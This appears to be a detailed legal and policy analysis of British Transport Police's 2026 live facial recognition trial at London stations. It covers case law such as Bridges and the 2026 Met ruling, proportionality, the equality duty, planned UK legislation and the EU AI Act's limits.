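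None of these surveys asked passengers about the cameras on the Underground, and TfL has not published a level of support from its 2024 research on women's safety. As of 5 December 2026, no survey of people who had walked through one of BTP's zones appears to have been published. A useful survey would ask them whether they wanted the trial to continue once they knew that the software scans everyone, that BTP's rules cover graffiti as well as sexual assault, and that the first half a million scans found nobody on the list.

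## Is the trial lawful?

No Act of Parliament specifically authorises the police in England and Wales to use live facial recognition (LFR). British Transport Police (BTP) relies instead on general police powers, human rights, data protection and equality law, and its own rules. The courts have ruled twice on similar arrangements, against South Wales Police in 2020 and in favour of the Metropolitan Police (the Met) in April 2026. Under those rulings, BTP's rules are probably clear enough, but BTP would find it harder to show that every deployment was necessary and proportionate. As of 5 December 2026, there is no known court ruling on the trial.

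### The powers BTP relies on

Many police powers come from the common law, which judges have built up through their decisions. It gives officers a duty to prevent and detect crime and lets them take the steps they think necessary to do so. On the railway, BTP's constables have the same powers as other constables.

In 2019 the High Court held that these powers cover LFR. According to Holgate and Farbey, the judges in the 2026 case, the court reasoned that police may make reasonable use of anyone's photograph to prevent crime or find a suspect, even if they have no interest in the person it shows. Police need an Act of Parliament only for "intrusive methods", such as taking fingerprints, swabbing someone for DNA or entering private property. The court did not count LFR as intrusive because it requires no physical contact or entry.

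On this view, intrusion is physical. Nobody disputed the point when the 2019 case went to appeal, and the claimants in the 2026 case accepted it, so it is settled for now. One could still argue that police should need Parliament's permission to take either a template or a fingerprint, since a template can identify someone much as a fingerprint can.

The custody images on the watchlist have a firmer legal basis. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets police photograph people they detain at a police station and use the pictures to prevent and detect crime.

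Having a power to use LFR is only the start. In British Transport Police's *LFR Legal Mandate* (2026), which sets out the legal case for the trial, the force accepts that its common law duties "do not provide a complete legal basis". Three Acts limit how it can use the power:

- **The Human Rights Act 1998** requires BTP to respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, including the right to private life.
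- **The Data Protection Act 2018**, in Part 3, lets police process sensitive data such as face templates only when this is "strictly necessary" for law enforcement.
- **The Equality Act 2010** requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes, ages and other protected groups.

Part 3 also requires the police to have a suitable policy document and to meet at least one condition listed in the Act. British Transport Police names four that may apply: statutory purposes, the administration of justice, protecting someone's vital interests, and safeguarding children and people at risk. A force looking for someone wanted by a court can easily meet one of these. Strict necessity is much harder to show, because the force must first consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

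### The two questions under Article 8

Article 8 of the Convention protects the right to respect for private and family life. A public authority may interfere with this right only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for a purpose such as public safety or preventing crime. LFR interferes with the right of everyone it scans, so BTP has to satisfy both requirements, which lawyers treat as separate questions of legality and proportionality.

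To meet the legality requirement, the police must publish rules that people can understand and that let them foresee roughly when and how the police will use the power. The rules need not be in an Act, so a published force policy can count, and they need not cover every situation. But they must not give officers so much discretion that the outcome depends on "the will of those who apply it", as Lord Sumption, a Supreme Court judge, put it. The more intrusive the power, the more precise the rules must be.

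To decide whether an interference is proportionate, British courts ask:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the aim?
3. Could the authority have used something less intrusive without giving up too much of the aim?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected?

A measure can pass the legality test and fail the proportionality test, or the reverse. Parliament could write clear rules telling the police to scan every shopper in Britain for people with overdue library books, but the scanning would still be disproportionate. Using LFR once to find a murderer could be proportionate, yet it would fail the legality test if the force had no published rules.

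### *Bridges*: the rules that failed

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, brought the first case, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, because he believed the force had scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest, the Law Gazette reported. He was not on a watchlist and officers did not stop him. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled largely in his favour.

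The Court of Appeal asked who the force could put on a watchlist and where it could use the cameras. Some categories were clear enough, such as suspects and people wanted on a warrant. But the force could also list "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. None of its documents contained criteria for choosing a location. Individual officers therefore had too much discretion on both points, so the use of LFR was not in accordance with the law.

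However, the court did not demand especially strict rules. Bridges's lawyers had argued in the High Court that police should use LFR only where they had good reason to expect a wanted person, only at places such as airports and large events, and only to find serious criminals. Neither court thought the law required these limits. Covering bicycle theft and graffiti therefore does not in itself make BTP's rules unlawful, although deployments for such offences are harder to justify as proportionate.

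Bridges lost on proportionality. The Court of Appeal regarded the effect on him as negligible, partly because the software deleted his data almost immediately. It called this automatic deletion "crucial".

He won on the equality duty because South Wales Police had never satisfied itself, through its own checks or independent ones, that the software did not have an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased, but it held that the manufacturer's wish to keep commercial information secret did not excuse the force's failure to find out. The court also found the force's data protection impact assessment inadequate because it had not dealt with the risks of leaving so much to officers' discretion.

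### Shaun Thompson's stop

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner, was on his way home from a shift with Street Fathers, a volunteer group that tries to keep young people out of violence. Near London Bridge station, the Met's software wrongly matched him with his brother, who was on its watchlist and whom police suspected of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

According to Holgate and Farbey, officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after checking police records about his brother and seeing a picture of Thompson's passport on his phone. His supporters say officers also inspected him for scars and tattoos. They give the length of the stop as "almost 30 minutes" in Big Brother Watch's *Met police face major legal challenge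 over use of live facial recognition* and as more than 20 minutes in its *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*.

The Met's similarity threshold was then 0.60. Between January and early September 2024, its cameras produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces. The Met raised the threshold to 0.64 in late July, and none of its 453 alerts between 11 September and the end of the year was false. BTP uses the same setting, so a repeat of Thompson's case is less likely in its trial. But close relatives can look very alike, and a higher threshold would not have addressed the officers' conduct after the alert, when they threatened to arrest Thompson even though they already doubted he was the right man.

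The second claimant, Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, saw the stop. The cameras had never misidentified her, but she said she stayed away from a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation because the Met had announced it would use LFR there. She avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason.

Thompson and Carlo began their claim in May 2024. The Met then reviewed its policy, accepted that parts were unclear and might seem more permissive than intended, and published a new one on 11 September. It also paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants dropped their case against the old policy. As a result, the High Court never decided whether the Met had acted lawfully when it stopped him.

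As Big Brother Watch says, the new policy removed broad watchlist categories for "victims", "associates" and people at "risk of harm", but the Met can still list victims of serious crime and vulnerable people if it has specific intelligence that they are likely to be at the location.

### What the High Court decided in 2026

The remaining challenge was to the new policy. The claimants argued that it breached Article 8 and, as a second ground, Articles 10 and 11, which protect freedom of expression and of assembly. Both grounds depended on whether the rules were clear enough, so the judges considered them together. The claimants accepted that the Met had the power to use LFR and did not argue that its use was disproportionate.

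The dispute was mainly about crime hotspots. The Met's policy defines a hotspot as an area about 300 to 500 metres across that is in the top quarter of its police district for crime or for how fast crime is rising. In practice, the Met divides London into a grid of hexagons and scores each one on how many crimes occurred there over three years, how harmful they were and how many days they occurred on. It can put cameras in a hotspot or on the routes into it, up to about 300 metres away.

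Martin Utley, a professor of operational research whom the claimants had asked to model these rules, estimated that they allowed cameras in 85 per cent of London. Part of the reason is that an area can qualify as a hotspot with either a high crime rate or a fast-rising one, so hotspots could in principle cover up to half the city before the access routes are added. The Met replied that much of this area was river, gardens and private buildings, and that the hotspots where it could actually deploy covered only 7.6 per cent. Utley then repeated the calculation for roads and paths alone and got 62 per cent.

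Holgate and Farbey decided that none of these figures mattered to the case. That is sound reasoning about legality, because the size of the area a rule covers does not determine whether the rule is clear or arbitrary. The ruling is therefore not a finding that the Met uses LFR in the right number of places.

The claimants also objected that "operational experience" was too vague a basis for the Met to identify a hotspot. The judges disagreed, because the experience has to show that crime in the area is in the top quarter. They took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge of policing London, not one officer's hunch.

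The claimants' best argument was that the Met could look for a person in a part of London where it had no reason to expect them. Nothing stopped it from putting a man who lived and offended in the south-west on the watchlist for a deployment in the north-east. The judges replied that the policy does link some people to the place, because they must be suspected of a type of offence that is common in the hotspot. The Met admitted there was no such link for suspected serious criminals, people wanted by the courts or certain high-risk offenders. For these groups the judges relied on the rest of the policy, above all the requirement that an officer consider proportionality before every deployment.

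They added that as long as a watchlist could be used to find somebody, adding more names did not affect the intrusion on innocent people. This is true of the scan, which takes a moment however long the list is. But a longer list makes false matches more likely, as test results cited earlier in the same judgment show, and so increases the risk of innocent people being stopped by mistake.

On 21 April 2026 the judges dismissed the claim on both grounds. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reported that Carlo said she and Thompson planned to appeal. Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. As of 5 December 2026, there are no known reports of a court granting permission to appeal or hearing the appeal.

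### What the ruling left open

The Met won a narrower case than the headlines suggested. William Page, a legal academic at Birmingham Law School, points out that the court never considered whether the Met's use of LFR was necessary. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also lists three other questions that it left unanswered:

- **Discrimination.** The claimants feared that the Met would use the cameras disproportionately in areas where many people from ethnic minorities live, but they barely developed the argument. The judges accepted that a discriminatory policy could fail on legality.
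- **Repeated watchlists.** Two of the Met's lists were exactly the same length, which suggested that it had used one list in two places. The judges thought this possible, but said it concerned how the Met applied its policy, not whether the policy was lawful.
- **Permanent cameras.** The judges declined to speculate about them.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that enforces equality law, had asked the court to treat LFR as more intrusive than the Court of Appeal did in 2020, because artificial intelligence had developed so fast. The judges saw no evidence that the technology had changed significantly. A better-prepared case might persuade a court otherwise, but until then other police forces can rely on the 2020 assessment.

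### Are BTP's rules clear enough?

Much of BTP's policy closely follows the Met's. It has similar types of deployment, the same chain of command and almost the same instructions on proportionality, including the comparison between a busy central London street and a quiet suburban park. The High Court's reasons for upholding the Met's policy therefore mostly apply to BTP's. But the two policies differ on who can be put on a watchlist and where the cameras can go, the points that decided *Bridges*.

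| | Met policy, September 2024 | BTP documents, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects at a crime hotspot | People wanted locally for types of offence common there, and anyone the Met suspects of serious crime | People BTP wants for offences in its published categories |
| Link between person and place | Type of offence for some groups, none for others | Lives or offends in the same police division, or intelligence suggests they will pass |
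| Definition of a hotspot | 300 to 500 metres across, in the top quarter for crime or for its growth | Depends on how frequent and severe serious offences are, with no stated size or cut-off |
| Other reasons for choosing a place | An event under threat, critical infrastructure or specific intelligence | The same, plus the movement of offenders through transport hubs |

BTP is in a much better position than South Wales Police was on who can be listed. It has published a long list of offences and explained when each one qualifies. Its rules look tighter than the Met's in one respect, because every person BTP wants for an offence must have some link to the division. But the division contains both Croydon and central London, so nearly everybody BTP is looking for in London will meet that condition.

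BTP's documents contradict each other, for instance about which photographs it can use, and this weakens its legal position. In the Met's case, nobody disputed that the policy was published and comprehensible, but a claimant against BTP could argue that even a careful reader can't tell which of its rules applies. A court might well treat the contradictions as merely bad drafting, since the formal criteria are fairly clear, but BTP could easily remove the risk by correcting the documents.

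British Transport Police (BTP) gives less detail on where the cameras can go. Its trial covers only railway property, and stations have obvious boundaries, so it doesn't need a grid of hexagons, but it does need a way of choosing between stations. In its legal mandate, BTP says it scores serious offences on a risk matrix to find hotspots, but it gives no minimum score that a station must reach. It also counts the volume of passengers at transport hubs as a reason to expect offenders there.

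That last reason could justify cameras at any large station. By contrast, Lindsey Chiswick, who is responsible for LFR at the Met, said in evidence to the High Court that the force looks for crime rather than crowds. Her examples of busy places that would not count as hotspots included Caledonian Road Tube station and Blackfriars railway station. If BTP could choose a station merely because many people use it, its officers would have nearly as much freedom as officers had in South Wales.

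BTP's policy does contain other limits. A proactive deployment must be supported by crime data or intelligence and take place at a location that the force's tasking group has agreed. The policy does not include "operational experience" as a basis for choosing a station, so the claimants' objection to that phrase in the Met's policy does not apply here. These limits are probably enough. South Wales Police had no criteria for location, and the Court of Appeal said it did not want to be too prescriptive about what a new policy should contain. Still, BTP has the figures to calculate a cut-off, such as the quarter of London stations with the most serious crime, and would be safer if it published one.

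The courts also gave great weight to deletion. BTP's software deletes the templates of people who cause no alert, as *Bridges* requires. BTP keeps video for 31 days, which is unlikely to make the trial unlawful by itself, since the Met keeps its footage for the same period and the High Court did not object. On the Met's screens, however, the software blurs the faces of people it has not matched, and BTP's policy doesn't mention blurring. If BTP's operators can see every face, its system protects passers-by less than the one the High Court upheld.

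### Has BTP met the equality duty?

*Bridges* is still the main authority on how the equality duty applies to LFR, because Thompson and Carlo brought no separate challenge under it. The duty concerns how a public body reaches its decisions. BTP must make reasonable enquiries and take the answers seriously, but it need not prove that its software treats every group identically.

BTP has done more to check for bias than South Wales Police had. Before the trial began, it had the results of the National Physical Laboratory's test of NeoFace, and it has since revised its equality assessment twice. A court would probably accept that BTP tried to find out whether the software is biased, but a claimant could argue that the test is old and may not cover the version BTP uses.

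BTP's watchlists are a weaker point. When the trial began, BTP had no breakdown of who was on them, which made it hard to consider how they would affect different groups. The commanders' reviews that it promised in August would partly correct this, but by then the trial had been running for six months.

BTP also cannot cite the 2026 ruling as proof that the software is fair. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, recorded Chiswick's description of the laboratory's report as showing no statistically significant differences by race or gender. Nobody challenged this description or referred the judges to the report's text. Mansfield, who wrote the report, did find a significant difference in false matches at a low threshold. The duty also lasts as long as the trial, so BTP has to consider newer evidence, such as the Met's ten false alerts in a year, eight of which involved Black people.

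### Does a station change the balance?

Even if BTP's rules are clear, each deployment must be proportionate. BTP's policy treats a busy place as one where people expect less privacy. That is reasonable up to a point, since passengers on a concourse know that other people and many cameras can see them. But a camera is harder to avoid in a station than on a shopping street, where people can usually cross the road or shop elsewhere. A commuter has to go through the station and may have no practical route to the platform that avoids the mast.

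A regular commuter may pass the cameras at several deployments. The software deletes her template each time, so the scans don't build up into a record of her journeys. A court following *Bridges* would therefore probably still consider the effect on her small, provided officers didn't stop her. If the only way to the platform led through the zone, BTP would break its promise of an alternative route, and the court might take a different view.

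In an individual's case, the Court of Appeal gave no extra weight to the number of people affected, but British Transport Police (BTP) instructs authorising officers to consider it and to treat more extensive interference as a reason against a deployment. An authorising officer who ignored the size of the crowd would depart from the force's policy, and courts generally expect public bodies to follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to.

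The purpose of people's journeys can change the balance too. BTP's legal mandate requires officers to take particular care near a place of worship, during religious festivals and when a demonstration is due to pass a deployment. The Equality and Human Rights Commission told the High Court that police need a stronger justification for using LFR at protests, and the same reasoning would apply to cameras at the Tube exit nearest a protest.

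### Does a long run without matches make the trial unlawful?

Officers who search a house under a valid warrant and find nothing have still acted lawfully, because lawfulness depends on what they knew when they decided to search. For the trial, BTP could rely in February on the Met's arrests to argue that LFR was likely to work at stations too.

That argument weakened as the trial went on without a correct alert. By the deployment at Victoria, an officer could no longer rely on the Met's results alone to show a rational connection between the cameras and finding wanted people. The officer also needed a reason to expect that the next deployment would be different from the earlier ones.

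BTP might have had such a reason. It might have had intelligence about a particular suspect, drawn up a longer watchlist or chosen a station near the homes of several people on it. Moving to the Underground was also a change, though a small one at Victoria. BTP's written authorisations should show its officers' reasons. If the officers repeated the February reasoning without mentioning the results since then, the later deployments would be the most open to challenge.

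British Transport Police (BTP) also can't easily justify the scanning by saying that it is a trial. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act requires the processing to be strictly necessary for a law enforcement purpose, which means preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, carrying out sentences or protecting public security. Finding out whether live facial recognition works on the railway is a sensible aim, and BTP can't learn how many wanted people pass through a station without scanning the public, but evaluating a product is not a law enforcement purpose. Each scan of the public therefore needs a realistic prospect of finding somebody, whatever BTP might learn from it. BTP seems to recognise the difference between testing and law enforcement, because it runs its tests on staff volunteers under the general data protection rules and not under Part 3.

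A court could accept BTP's aim of identifying people "in real time", which rules out most alternatives and so makes the test easier to meet. It could instead ask what is necessary to arrest the people on the list, in which case half a million scans without a correct alert would count heavily against the force. The High Court did not have to choose between these approaches in April, because nobody had raised the question.

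Outside the courts, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can investigate a force and order it to stop unlawful processing. British Transport Police's *LFR Data Protection Impact Assessment Stage 1* (2026) describes LFR as an example of processing "likely to result in high risk". Under its procedure, BTP must refer a project to the Commissioner if a high risk remains that it cannot reduce. BTP rated none of the remaining risks as high, so by its own scoring it did not have to refer the trial. This result depended partly on its doubtful rating of the risk that passengers would not know about the scan. Had BTP rated that risk as high, it would have had to find a better way of telling people about the cameras or consult the Commissioner before switching them on.

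## What new rules is the government preparing?

The government has promised a law on police use of facial recognition but has not published a draft, so there are no clauses yet to apply to a deployment at Victoria. Ministers plan to include the rules in a Police Reform Bill, which they announced in the King's Speech in May 2026. As of 5 December 2026, there were no reports that they had introduced the bill in Parliament.

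### Why ministers want a new law

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, consulted the public from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. British Transport Police (BTP) switched on its cameras at London Bridge the day before the consultation closed, so hardly anyone who replied could draw on the trial.

The department's consultation paper, *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), says that police already have a legal basis for using LFR, but that it comes from a "patchwork" of common law, human rights, equality and data protection law. To understand why police can scan faces on their high street, people in Croydon would have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and the local force's own documents. A passenger at Victoria would have to read a similar set of documents.

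The department contrasted the rules for facial images with those for DNA and fingerprints. Parliament has set out when police can take, keep and use DNA and fingerprints, but the rules for facial images leave more to officers' discretion, and no dedicated statutory body oversees them.

Ministers also decided to legislate because they concluded that the present law does not give police enough confidence to use facial recognition "at significantly greater scale". The new law is therefore meant to help police use LFR more as well as to restrain them. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) agreed that the current framework fails both the police and the public.

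### What the consultation proposed

The Home Office proposed that the law should cover law enforcement bodies, and named BTP as one. These bodies could use the technology to prevent, investigate and prosecute crime, carry out sentences and protect public security. The Data Protection Act already lists these purposes, so this part would change little for BTP.

The department asked whether the seriousness of an offence should affect when police can use the technology, but did not propose a list of offences or a minimum sentence. It pointed to an existing list of "qualifying offences", which includes sexual, violent, terrorism and burglary offences. How long police can keep someone's DNA depends partly on whether they arrested the person for an offence on that list. If Parliament used a similar list for LFR, BTP could still look for burglars but probably not for graffiti artists.

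The department also suggested that some uses should need approval from a more senior officer or an independent body. At present a superintendent normally authorises LFR, as the College of Policing recommends. The consultation left open which deployments, if any, should need outside approval.

The department proposed a single regulator that would take over the work of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator. It listed 12 powers the regulator could have, including investigating misuse, taking complaints from anyone, ordering a police force to correct a breach and asking a court for an injunction.

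### What ministers have promised since

The department had said it would respond within 12 weeks but took almost nine months. It received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails, which it did not treat as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

The government responded on 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) commits the government to a statutory framework with specific powers and duties, covering "other public bodies" as well as law enforcement. That could matter for Transport for London (TfL), which ran the fare-evasion cameras at Willesden Green itself. The new rules will apply to such software only if the bill covers its technology and purpose.

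The department set out its main commitments in an announcement the same day, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026):

- Police may use facial recognition only when it is proportionate and based on intelligence, and when officers believe wanted people could be in the area.
- Independent testers must check any technology the police use for bias by age, gender and race.
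- A new watchdog will oversee the police and, in extreme cases, can ask a court to stop a force using the technology.
- The government will write a statutory code of practice for police in consultation with the watchdog, and a separate code for businesses.

The detailed rules will probably arrive some time after the Act, because ministers want to consult the watchdog on the code. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asked whether the new body would have enough money and expertise.

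Whether a rule goes in the Act or in a code matters because a code is usually easier to change. If the Act barred children under 13 from watchlists, ministers would normally need new legislation to lift the ban. BTP currently excludes them, but only as a rule of its own pilot.

On 25 November, without waiting for the bill, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. The committee is asking, among other things, what governance would keep such technology proportionate. Written evidence is due by 3 February, according to the committee's *New inquiry* (2026).

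### What would change at a Tube station?

Suppose BTP returns to Victoria after the law takes effect, with 1,000 people on its watchlist. The superintendent would have to believe that wanted people could be in the area. If each person on the list had a 1 in 1,300 chance of passing the cameras, as the Met's results imply, the chance that at least one would pass is about 54 per cent. The superintendent could honestly believe that wanted people could be present, so the test as announced would probably not have prevented the trial.

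A stricter version would require reasonable grounds to expect each person on the list to appear. BTP could then no longer rely on the fact that railway offenders travel around, and its lists would get shorter. The trial's failure to find anyone is a good argument for the stricter version, since BTP's officers already had to consider something close to the looser one.

The word "wanted" could make a bigger difference, because BTP can also put people on its watchlists who may be obeying their bail conditions or court orders. Read literally, the commitment would rule out deployments aimed only at them. But ministers probably don't intend this, because the Home Office praised a similar use in the same announcement. At this year's Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching orders or notification requirements.

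If the testing rule applied to the exact version of the software in use, BTP would have to show that its NeoFace M40 is the same as the V4 that the National Physical Laboratory tested, or get M40 tested. The government also plans a public register of the AI that police forces use and the steps they took to check its reliability, though Statewatch found no further details. An entry for BTP could show whether M40 and V4 are the same.

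The watchdog would bring the clearest change by checking compliance from outside, whereas BTP monitors its own pilot. An injunction is too slow to stop a five-hour deployment, but it could stop a force from holding the next one. For smaller breaches, an order to correct a watchlist or move a sign would be more useful, and the consultation included such orders among the watchdog's possible powers.

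Passengers might also learn more about each deployment. In May, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, was asked whether all forces would have to publish consistent figures on LFR. She replied that the framework would give "due consideration to reporting and transparency" (Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026)), which falls well short of a duty to publish. A duty to publish the length of each watchlist and the true recognition rate would have made BTP's results much easier to explain.

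An amendment to another bill, which the House of Lords considered in January, would require a senior officer to confirm that LFR "will not be in use" before imposing conditions on a protest march, unless Parliament had approved a statutory code (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). No such code exists yet. The rule would be hard to apply to the railway, because in London the Met would normally set the conditions for a march while BTP would run any cameras at the nearest Tube station, and the amendment does not specify which force's cameras it covers.

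### What regulators, police and campaigners want

Almost everyone who has taken a public position supports a law specifically on LFR, including the campaigners who most oppose the technology. The law's supporters disagree about how much it should forbid.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) supports police use of facial recognition if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent and has effective safeguards. In its *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), it mainly asks that data protection law stay central. This request is partly about which regulator is responsible for what. If a passenger complains that BTP kept her picture too long, both the ICO and the new watchdog might be responsible, and Webster has warned that poor coordination could leave gaps or duplicate work.

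Webster wants the watchdog to be able to audit and inspect forces as well as advise them. He has watched recent deployments and found that practice differs between forces, which supports the case for national standards.

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents senior officers, does not appear to have published a view on the November plans. In its announcement, the Home Office quoted Al Murray, director of the new national centre PoliceAI, who said a clearer framework would help forces adopt the technology consistently and with public confidence. It also quoted Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who backed legal safeguards and independent oversight. Because the Home Office chose both quotations, they are poor evidence of whether chief officers would accept stricter limits, such as asking a judge's permission before each deployment.

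In *Civil Liberties Risks to Watch For in the King’s Speech* (2026), Big Brother Watch called for the law to reserve police use of facial recognition for "the most serious cases – like in the rest of Europe". Liberty asked for clear and consistent rules on how police use the technology, and for rigorous oversight by the new regulator.

Gikay (2026), a legal academic at Brunel University, proposed a compromise in which police would keep approving most deployments themselves, but an independent body would have to approve specified kinds that need closer scrutiny. Gikay also wants a single place where people can complain and seek redress, which would help a traveller whom officers stop after a false alert. The approval system could work for BTP if the law specified which deployments needed outside approval, an obvious example being those at stations where passengers have no practical way to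 avoid the cameras.

### Should police expand LFR before the law exists?

On 26 January 2026, while the consultation was still open, the government announced a large expansion of facial recognition in its white paper on police reform. Ruth Ehrlich of Liberty (2026) said the government was "undermining its own consultation". Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch had already argued that ministers should halt police use of the technology until they had decided on the law, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) asked for a pause in the roll-out of 40 new vans and for Parliament to examine a draft of the bill first.

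The government went ahead with the expansion, and by November it was spending £11 million to triple the number of LFR vans available to police forces in England and Wales.

Ministers can reply that police already have a legal basis, which the High Court's April ruling supports, and that a pause would leave some dangerous people at large for longer. The Met's arrests give this argument weight. But the department's reason for legislating was that the present framework was inadequate for much wider use, so it is odd to fund that use first. Expansion also makes strict limits harder to pass later, because forces will have bought equipment and trained staff that the limits would leave idle.

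The argument for going ahead before a law is passed is weaker for BTP than for the Met. BTP made no arrests from alerts between February and July, so a pause would not have prevented any. The trial can still be worth running if its results help Parliament write the rules, but BTP has published no evaluation. The Home Office cited Croydon and Notting Hill as successes in its November announcement and did not mention the railway trial.

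### How the European Union limits live scanning

In January the Green MP Siân Berry asked the Home Secretary whether the British framework would match the European Union's AI Act (Parallel Parliament, *Police Reform White Paper Debate*, 2026). The Act is an example of what a stricter law might look like, though it does not bind the British Transport Police.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification, which includes LFR, in places open to the public. A member state can pass a law allowing exceptions, but only where the use is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

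1. searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
2. preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
3. finding or identifying someone suspected of one of 16 listed types of offence, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

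Before each use, police must get permission from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, and limit the time and area of each use and the people they look for.

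A member state can keep the full ban or add stricter conditions, so there is no single European practice. Big Brother Watch is right that EU law is much more restrictive than British law. But Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warned Britain against copying the Act because its safeguards are vague. One example is the phrase "strictly necessary", which is already in British data protection law and which BTP considers its trial to satisfy.

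### Which part of BTP's watchlist would qualify?

The table applies the EU list to offences that BTP can look for. It also shows how many people in a Home Office survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales thought LFR was acceptable for each type of offence.

| Offence | Type of offence in the survey | Found LFR acceptable | On the EU list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape | Sexual violence | 87% | Yes |
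| Groping an adult | Sexual violence | 87% | No |
| Actual bodily harm | Violent crime causing injury | 84% | No |
| Stalking | Stalking, harassment | 78% | No |
| Robbery | Burglary, theft, robbery | 76% | Only if armed or organised |
| Burglary | Burglary, theft, robbery | 76% | No |
| Bicycle theft | Burglary, theft, robbery | 76% | No |
| Graffiti | Arson or criminal damage | 75% | No |
| Importing drugs | Drug offences | 67% | Yes |

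Most of these offences would not qualify, mainly because theft is not on the list. The minimum sentence is less of an obstacle, because theft, even of a bicycle, carries up to seven years in England.

The EU rule would also exclude much of what TfL wants from the trial. BTP could use LFR to look for a rapist, but generally not for a man who stalks women or gropes them on trains. A British law modelled on the Act would need a longer list of offences if Parliament wanted LFR to help with most violence against women and girls on the Underground.

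The survey suggests that the public would accept a longer list, but it grouped minor offences with serious ones. Someone who accepted LFR for "burglary, theft, robbery" may have been thinking of an armed robber rather than a bicycle thief. The figures are therefore better evidence that the public supports using LFR to find stalkers than that it supports using LFR to find people who paint graffiti.

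People on bail or under court orders would mostly fall outside the EU exceptions if BTP only wanted to check that they were obeying their conditions. An old terrorism conviction would also not be enough without a genuine threat or a current investigation. The Act does allow police to search for missing people, whom BTP has left off its watchlists.

Police would need outside approval even for a watchlist made up entirely of suspected rapists and armed robbers. Under this requirement, a judge or independent authority, rather than the superintendent, would have decided whether BTP could scan passengers at Victoria on 11 August, and would have needed objective evidence that the deployment was necessary. BTP would have had to explain why it expected to find someone on the list there after scanning more than half a million faces without a correct alert.
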